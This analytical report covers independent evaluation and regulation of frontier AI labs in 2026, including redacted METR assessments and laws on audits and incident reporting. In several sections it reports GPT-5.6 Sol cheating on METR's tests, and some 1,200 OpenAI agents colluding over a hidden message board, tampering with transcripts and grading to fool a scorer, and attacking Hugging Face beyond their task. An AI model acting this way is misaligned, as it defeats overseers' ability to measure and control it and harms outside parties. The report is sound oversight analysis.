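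METR also used its own judgement about what to leave out. It mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some redactions of supporting details went unmentioned. It dropped some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little to do with the main question. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so customers choosing between them would learn little about which was safer. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies influenced these choices. A reader of the summary commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation, which is hard to dispute while participation is voluntary.

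Covering four companies together probably made the conclusion easier to publish, because no company had to make the admission alone.

### Why METR couldn't measure GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon". METR gives a model software tasks that would take a skilled person different amounts of time, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task it found hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests.

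The estimate therefore depended on what METR did with the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | — |

Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves 5 honestly, cheats on 10 and fails 5. Its success rate is 25% if cheating counts as failure and 75% if it counts as success. If the tester leaves out the 10 tasks with cheating, the rate is 50%, but it is based on half as many tasks. METR lost all its data on several of the most informative long tasks by leaving out attempts with cheating, which is why the middle interval is so wide. Its upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

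METR's standard method gives the first figure, but METR considered none of the three a robust measurement, because the model could get passing scores without doing the tasks. The confidentiality agreement didn't cause this problem, and more access to OpenAI might not have solved it.

METR's own test had failed, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer. From these, it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models and couldn't fully automate AI research.

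OpenAI did approve a text that described its new model as a record cheater, which is some evidence that a company's right of approval doesn't always keep bad news out. The warning was also useful. A few weeks later, OpenAI ran the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, with GPT-5.6 Sol among the models, and many of the agents again looked for ways to cheat. METR had been somewhat reassured by OpenAI's ability to catch such behaviour, but that reassurance looks less justified now that an attack has gone on for days.

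### How fast is Anthropic's research?

METR had disagreed with Anthropic about automated research for months before its November assessment. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion on the subject. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR thought the survey was poor evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI substantially speeding up research.

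In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR was able to read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public one. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was a speedup of just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

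This is the clearest case of an invited evaluator publishing something that the company had left out. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but the omission matters because the public version sounded like a confident no when the private one had left the question open. Only someone who had read both versions could have pointed this out.

METR's own assessment followed on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of them judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

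METR's factor of two compares recent progress with past progress, while Anthropic's, in its August statement, compares research with AI to research without it. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, so AI multiplied it by about 1.7 (or somewhat more, if AI was already helping in the earlier period). The headline figure therefore doesn't contradict what Anthropic said in August. METR's complaint that Anthropic understated the acceleration relies more on the private figures.

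Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago, but omitted that it applied only to well-specified tasks.

### What readers can check

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR said the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

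METR had seen much more than this evidence, from which a reader could reasonably conclude that progress had sped up only a little. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list, which includes internal data on each stage of training, the computing power used for it, and forecasts for a future model. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Mowshowitz thinks METR was hinting at a stronger case than the one it could publish.

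Internal access changed the public evidence in one important way. According to Mowshowitz, once the chart includes Anthropic's internal models, people can no longer argue, as they could from released models alone, that the company's progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The new estimate was still close to what Anthropic had already published. A recent system card for one of its Haiku models had implied about 1.7.

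METR's assessment includes a table of important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. METR states that it describes every redaction important to its conclusions, either in the table or at the relevant place in the text. Readers can therefore learn that METR examined a subject, that the evidence mattered and that Anthropic removed it. For example, METR reported seeing no research bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. Because the redaction is disclosed, readers can ask for that analysis.

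Readers can't tell from a list of missing evidence how strong that evidence was. This matters a lot here because METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Another expert might have read the same data and settled on 1.4. Outsiders can't repeat that judgement the way they could a calculation.

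Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had objected to this kind of reporting six weeks earlier. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. A financial auditor can keep a client's records confidential partly because other accountants know how the auditor should have examined them. AI evaluators are still inventing their methods, so other researchers need to see the evidence to find mistakes.

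The right to redact matters more when evaluators see more. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was done under much harsher terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions, but they had seen only one internal document. The November team had better terms and far more access, but redactions removed most of its best evidence. Anthropic says it gives evaluators access so that they can understand its systems more nearly as well as it does. The November assessment narrowed that gap for METR, but left much of it in place for everyone else.

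### Parliament asks for the full version

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but repeated its worry about helping other developers. White also accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

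Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but pointed out that Anthropic could still show it privately to a committee with a duty to examine the risks. Byrne also thought Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne has the better argument, because Anthropic has already let outsiders read the material in confidence. Its worry about rivals can't by itself explain why a parliamentary committee may not read it too. Anthropic could argue that politicians are more likely to leak than METR is, but White doesn't argue this in the letter. In the United States, Mowshowitz has backed a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't simply decline a subpoena as it declined Byrne's first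 request.

### Six days on the Hugging Face breach

The inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face was much shorter, but the investigators published more of their evidence. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI invited them voluntarily, since the breach fell outside California's incident-reporting law.

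The evaluators reconstructed how about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents came to use a shared message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. On 8 July, OpenAI started tests on ExploitGym, a benchmark where an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw couldn't be exploited. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of one another in a system that OpenAI's agents used for installing software, and turned it into a message board.

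Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They didn't submit the flags because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. To fool the scorer, some researched how to swap in an easier target, and others tried to alter their own transcripts or tamper with the grading. The investigators think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up a transcript check, so submitting the flags would have been enough.

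One agent coordinated much of this. While it was active, it sent about 10% of the assignments on the board, and other agents passed its work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received a task that could be traced to it.

The public learned more from the outside investigation than from OpenAI's earlier presentation of the incident. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* credits the investigators with new details about how the agents communicated. It is less clear what OpenAI would have published without them, because it released its own technical report on the same day and used their findings to write it.

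The investigators' first visit lasted two days and was supposed to be the only one. OpenAI invited them back twice, after they questioned how it had put the datasets together and then said the transcripts were incomplete. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" meant a stage of one of the agents' projects, but it was usually the name of the coordinating agent. They might have published that mistake if they had only had the first two days.

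OpenAI also supplied about $400,000 of free model use, equal to roughly 5% of METR's spending in 2024. The investigators needed it to run AI agents, which did most of the analysis because the transcripts were far too long for people to read. They describe the agents as often unreliable.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but readers can see much more clearly where it did. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version. The investigators paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets to distinguish them from the agents' own words. They also state that, apart from what they note in the text, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

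The seven agreed questions limited the inquiry more than the redactions did. They included the order of events, how agents worked together and why agents joined an attack that they recognised as outside their task. The investigators weren't asked to examine earlier incidents in training, how OpenAI had investigated the breach or what it planned to change. Fortune (2026) reported that the activity leading up to the breach began in May, but the inquiry went back only to 26 June, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI has said that it now monitors its agents' reasoning and actions more closely. The inquiry offers no evidence for or against this claim, because the investigators didn't see OpenAI's report in advance or check its contents.

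The investigators couldn't query the main model, a limit that Goyal and colleagues also note, so they could read what the agents had done but couldn't rerun the situation with one thing changed. For example, they couldn't tell from the transcripts whether the agents would still have built a message board if every task had been possible, which matters for preventing another attack.

The investigators acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Their account of what the agents did is probably more trustworthy than their praise for OpenAI's openness, because it came with messages and quoted reasoning.

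### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, who was METR's technical contact, along with Balesni and Wang. The dismissals became public about five weeks after METR published. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the breach.

OpenAI didn't say at first what confidential information the three dismissed safety researchers had allegedly shared or who had received it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It didn't link the dismissals to METR or to the breach.

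Korbak's account does link them to METR. Korbak says the reason OpenAI gave, aloud but not in writing, was how Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Wang described a different accusation, of having accessed an executive's email, but says OpenAI had granted that access for recruiting and the IT department never acted on a request to remove it. In their joint letter, the three denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking to The Information any concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. The Information had published an article on the subject in September.

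Both sides' accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share a document the employer hasn't cleared, and a company can enforce a real rule more harshly against people who have embarrassed it. OpenAI's policies and the messages in question would help settle the dispute, but OpenAI hasn't published a detailed account of the violations.

According to the letter, as reported by Bot Mutiny, the firings had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". If so, later evaluators will not get the kind of help that OpenAI's staff gave the Hugging Face investigators when they answered questions and collected data during an unusually busy period.

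The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much narrower access. OpenAI did not end that work, and it announced a new agreement with METR in November. The access it granted that month was narrow, but there is no public evidence that the dismissals were the reason.

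## Whether regulators and the public gain usable oversight

OpenAI could offer its evaluators narrow access in November because no law entitled them to more. Similarly, Anthropic wouldn't give Byrne's parliamentary committee the full version of work METR had already done.

Oversight is usable if officials or the public can obtain the evidence, understand it, and act on it in time to make a difference. A hobbyist who finds a flattery feature in Gemma on Neuronpedia has the evidence and may well understand it, but can't do much with it. The committee could hire people to explain METR's evidence, but it doesn't have that evidence.

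### What the law requires in December 2026

The table covers the main laws, bills and promises that apply to frontier developers. A dash means that the question doesn't arise.

| Measure | Status | Outside auditor required? | Who qualifies | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act enforceable since 2 August 2026; Code voluntary | Expected under the Code, with exceptions | Independent experts with good security who agree to confidentiality | AI Office, through the developer's own report |
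| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | — | — |
| New York, RAISE Act | Enacted | No | — | — |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed July 2026; audits from 2028 | Yes, every year | Competent firms with no financial tie to the developer | The developer; officials and the public get redacted copies |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Proposed in the House, July 2026 | Yes; the largest developers also need a licensed verifier | Auditors as in Illinois; verifiers need a federal licence | Verifiers report to the developer and the government at the same time |
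| US pre-release framework | Voluntary; text secret | None known | — | Federal government does the testing |
| White House Accord | Voluntary; signed 29 September 2026 | Yes, an "auditor or evaluator" | No criteria reported | A committee of the company's board |

The three state laws share a template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

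These laws have already changed what companies publish. CIO Dive reported that OpenAI released a governance framework in May 2026 in response to California's law and the EU's Code. But California doesn't require anyone to check that OpenAI follows it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Nonprofits that investigate without permission are therefore more important in California than they would be if the state had its own inspectors.

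### Why California wasn't owed a report on the Hugging Face breach

Developers have to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The attack on Hugging Face sounds like one, since the agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into another company. But California, New York and Illinois all define the term as one of four things, which Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compare with the breach:

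1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

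The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, which rules out the first three. The fourth is harder to rule out. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That seems too broad, because the exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena think the real obstacle is the last condition, since a break-in with little damage falls far short of mass casualties. They conclude that OpenAI "arguably" didn't have to report the breach.

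Goyal and colleagues, writing in July, treat the breach as outside the law. METR and Redwood Research have since reported that some agents tried to tamper with transcripts and grading, so the evidence of deception is now much better. A prosecutor could also argue that hundreds of agents joining an attack on a real company shows increased catastrophic risk. Treating the breach as outside the law is probably still the safer reading, but it is less certain than it was in July.

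By this definition, if someone stole a copy of the weights of OpenAI's most capable model, OpenAI wouldn't have to report the theft under the first category unless it led to death or injury.

A mandatory report might not have helped much. The state's reporting form, described in the text of the law on Counsel Stack, asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The report is exempt from public-records requests, and the public gets an anonymised yearly summary starting in 2027. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that under all three state laws, policymakers would get little more than a summary even when an incident qualified.

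The report wouldn't have been quick either. OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' role on 21 July. If it had discovered that role the same week, the report to California wouldn't have been due until early August. Illinois has a 72-hour deadline, but it also starts only when the developer learns what happened. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test.

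OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, so some officials may have learned more in private. Arnold and Llerena listed what officials would have needed to ask: how OpenAI detected the breach, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and what it would change before restarting the tests. METR and Redwood's inquiry didn't cover these questions because it dealt with the agents' behaviour, not the company's.

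### What an Illinois auditor will be able to do

Illinois's yearly audit goes further than the California and New York laws, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) and *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The details below come from the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version than the one the governor signed.

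Under the bill, an auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who know about frontier model safety. An accounting firm could probably meet this requirement by hiring a few specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, so Goodfire couldn't audit Anthropic, which is one of its investors. The developer may pay the auditor, but can't make the payment depend on the result. The bill leaves unclear whether free computing credits, which METR and AVERI accept, count as a financial interest.

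The auditor has a legal right to all the materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. METR has no such right at Anthropic. But the developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor who can't take notes would find it hard to write the "detailed assessment" of internal controls that the same bill requires.

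Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the secret. The state agency and the attorney general also get the redacted copy, and if they request access to the report, the bill again grants it "with redactions". The attorney general could probably obtain the full text in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue, which might be in the redacted text. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public-records requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some.

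The audit mainly checks whether the company followed its own framework. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes this as making companies submit their safety commitments to outside audits. This is useful when the commitments are demanding, but a developer that promises to run a weak sabotage test can pass just by running it.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.01% of that revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be 3%, or $300 million.

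### A federal bill with licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would go further. A bipartisan group led by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed the bill before two House committees in early September, with no recorded votes.

The bill would require two kinds of outside check. The first is a yearly compliance audit, copied almost word for word from Illinois. The second applies only to "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire an independent verification organisation to judge both whether their safety measures are adequate and whether they followed them.

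Under the *FRONTIER Act*, a 2026 bill in the US House of Representatives, verifiers would need a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Applicants would have to explain their methods and show that they are independent of the AI industry. The bill leaves the exact test of independence to later regulations, but some of the best-known nonprofits might struggle to pass it. Transluce, for example, got 38% of its 2025 revenue from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

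Under the bill, verifiers would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. They would report at least every six months, to the developer and the Under Secretary simultaneously. The developer couldn't remove material before an official read it, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI could in METR's work with them. Verifiers would also have to describe any material limit on their access.

Licensed verifiers could lose their licences if models they had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless they had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. This gives them a reason to be strict, which an auditor the developer chooses and pays usually lacks. It may also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness in case one matters later, leaving officials to work out which warnings are serious.

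Verifiers would have to apply a difficult standard, under which safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier thinks a model will speed up drug research and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping someone cause a disaster. The bill includes no method for weighing the benefit against the risk, and evaluators can't yet measure the risk, a problem that a licence won't solve.

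Regulators could act on what the verifiers found. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office explains that a verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use provisionally for 45 days, and for 90 days after a formal finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. Even this process would have been slow for Hugging Face, where KQED reported that the agents carried out more than 17,000 actions within hours.

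The bill would also fix part of the reporting problem. Loss of control would count as a critical safety incident whether or not anyone was hurt, and so would the theft of weights. The Hugging Face breach would probably qualify, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control".

The bill has two drawbacks. First, the Under Secretary could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing, those models could fall outside the law, and only Congress could bring them under it. Second, the bill would override state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports. Illinois would lose its audit, but the federal one largely duplicates it, so the loss would be small if the federal version works. The loss would be larger if a future administration were slow to license verifiers, because developers wouldn't have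 to hire one until the first licence was issued.

### Europe's powers to demand, test and recall

The EU already has much of what the FRONTIER Act promises. Since 2 August, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) sets out the four separate articles of the AI Act that grant these powers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Commission can evaluate a model before its release.

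The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, which gives nonprofits a route to access that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill. Developers who sign the Code of Practice should also have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The second exception could matter a good deal, since the field has perhaps a few dozen specialists for this work.

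According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web reported that they went to more than 30 providers (*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026). Some concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others copyright and transparency. Asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier pointed out that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

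A recall takes a model off the European market, which wouldn't have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because some of them ran on an unreleased model inside OpenAI's own test system. Europe also found out late. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. OpenAI published that post 12 days before the AI Office's powers began, so the next incident will be a fairer test of the office.

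Regulators may have enforcement powers without using them. Uuk (2026) reported in October, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, that the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Even if the AI Office receives 30 sets of technical documents, it needs staff who can tell a good sabotage test from a bad one.

### Washington's promises and the government institutes

The US has no federal audit law, but it has two voluntary arrangements. An executive order from June 2026 gives the government access to the most advanced models 30 days before release. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reported that an earlier draft called for 90 days. The framework that carries out the order is secret. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials showed companies the final version at a meeting in August and didn't let them photograph it. That version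 contained no process for reporting incidents to the public.

The other arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use.
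2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone else.

The Accord creates no legal duties. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, while Amodei called it only "a start". The auditor reports to people inside the company, so the public can't tell whether the auditor found anything. The signatories left open the possibility of later making the measures law. If that happens, the Accord may prove useful, because all six companies have already accepted the principle of an outside auditor.

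Government institutes do the pre-release testing. In May, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed to lead evaluations of unreleased models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement. Its research covers a range that few nonprofits could match, including the sandbagging game and the study of models trained to lie. It also builds its own software for reading transcripts.

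| | UK institute | US institute | EU AI Office | Nonprofit evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models before release | By agreement | By agreement; 30 days under the voluntary framework | Can demand access for an evaluation | By invitation |
| Can compel documents | No | No | Yes | No |
| Can penalise a developer | No | No | Yes | No |
| Can use secret government knowledge of weapons | Yes | Yes | Limited | No |
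| Free to criticise its own government | Hardly | Hardly | Hardly | Yes |

The UK and US institutes have more money and better access than most nonprofits, but no more power to demand access. The US window of 30 days is much longer than the one the UK institute had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It contains about 21 working days, just over the 20 that Charnock and colleagues consider a minimum, but it comes too late to catch problems during internal use.

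Nonprofits are most useful to these government institutes where the institutes are weakest. A nonprofit can publish findings that would embarrass a minister, and can investigate an incident in another country without causing a diplomatic problem. A government laboratory is the better choice for testing whether a model helps someone make a nerve agent.

### What officials have done with nonprofit work

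Officials have used nonprofits' work mainly for expertise and as a reason to ask questions. The EU AI Office's contracts with METR and Transluce are the clearest examples of officials buying expertise. Government researchers also use the field's public resources, as the UK institute's staff did when they found the unreliable labels in Liars' Bench.

Byrne's request to Anthropic is the best example of asking questions, and METR's list of the evidence it couldn't discuss helped make it possible.

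The uninvited investigators affected the debate faster. On 9 September, five days after the agents' message board was discovered on a German wiki, Axios reported that the wiki and the Hugging Face breach were prompting calls for public incident reporting. Regnier made the remark about recalls two days later. Uuk reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has since argued for an international agreement, citing cases of agents escaping, inserting malicious code and deceiving people. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the investigators, because OpenAI's own disclosures were in the news at the same time.

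Rules that a nonprofit changed are harder to find. AVERI endorsed the Illinois bill, but an endorsement doesn't show that AVERI's research shaped it. As Arnold and Llerena note, METR has argued that companies should report on risk periodically, because reports tied to a release encourage rushed assessments. Both the Illinois bill and the FRONTIER Act call for summaries of the risks from internal use every three months by default. This closely matches METR's argument, but neither text gives a source for the idea.

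No regulator is publicly known to have fined a developer or restricted a model because of a nonprofit's finding, and there is no well-documented case of a developer delaying a release because of one. The best evidence that testing has changed a product comes from the government institutes, whose work before release has led developers to fix safety problems. Nonprofits may have had similar effects that confidentiality agreements hide. AVERI's proposal that governments buy only audited models could give nonprofits' findings more influence, but there is little sign of it in purchasing rules yet.

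### Who else uses the tools and reports

Most people learn about this work from the news, which can leave out caveats, as Scripps News did when it reported METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed. A reader could learn that something important was happening without being able to judge it.

The tools have a smaller audience. Outside research, Docent's users include Bridgewater, and 3Blue1Brown has introduced Transluce's methods to viewers who would not read a paper about them. Nobody has published figures on how many of Neuronpedia's visitors are researchers, so claims that it gives "the public" a view inside AI are hard to assess. It may contribute most to oversight through students who use it and later work for a regulator.

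Transluce's incident reports list the websites that agents targeted, with dates, so an administrator at one of those sites can search its logs for the same requests. For a library or statistics office with no AI expertise, this is much more practical than a feature dictionary.

Members of the public can also take a finding to a regulator. The AI Act lets any person or organisation complain to the AI Office about a suspected violation. Businesses that build on someone else's model have a separate complaints procedure, and people who work with AI providers can report violations confidentially. In California and Illinois, anyone may report a critical safety incident to the state. Both states must review reports from developers, but they can choose whether to review reports from the public.

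### The four tests applied

| Kind of nonprofit work | Can officials or the public obtain the evidence? | Can they understand it? | Can they act on it? | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tools for open-weight models | Yes, but not for closed models | With training; many labels are wrong | Rarely, since findings may not apply to the product they use | Often late for the strongest models |
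| Uninvited investigation | Partly, from public records and outputs | Usually, when the records show something plain like an attempted break-in | They can complain or report it; only a regulator can compel a change | After the event, sometimes by months |
| Invited evaluation | Evaluators can; others get the redacted version | The conclusion, but often not the reasons | Mostly by asking for more | Potentially, because evaluators see models before release |
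| Professional audits | In Illinois from 2028, with redactions | Better, if reports state how much confidence they deserve | Illinois can fine the developer | Yearly, so too slow for an incident |

Uninvited investigation does better on the first two tests than one would expect given its lack of access. Invited evaluators have the best chance of finding evidence in time, but they depend on the company to pass it on. Waiting for public traces can delay disclosure by months. The public learned only in September about the requests the agents made to the US Department of Education in June.

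California could make uninvited investigations more useful quite cheaply by requiring its Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports from qualified outsiders, as it already reviews those from developers. The office would also have to accept reports of incidents in which nobody was hurt. Otherwise, an investigator who found stolen model weights on a public server would have evidence that the state could obtain and understand, but the developer would have had no duty to report the incident.
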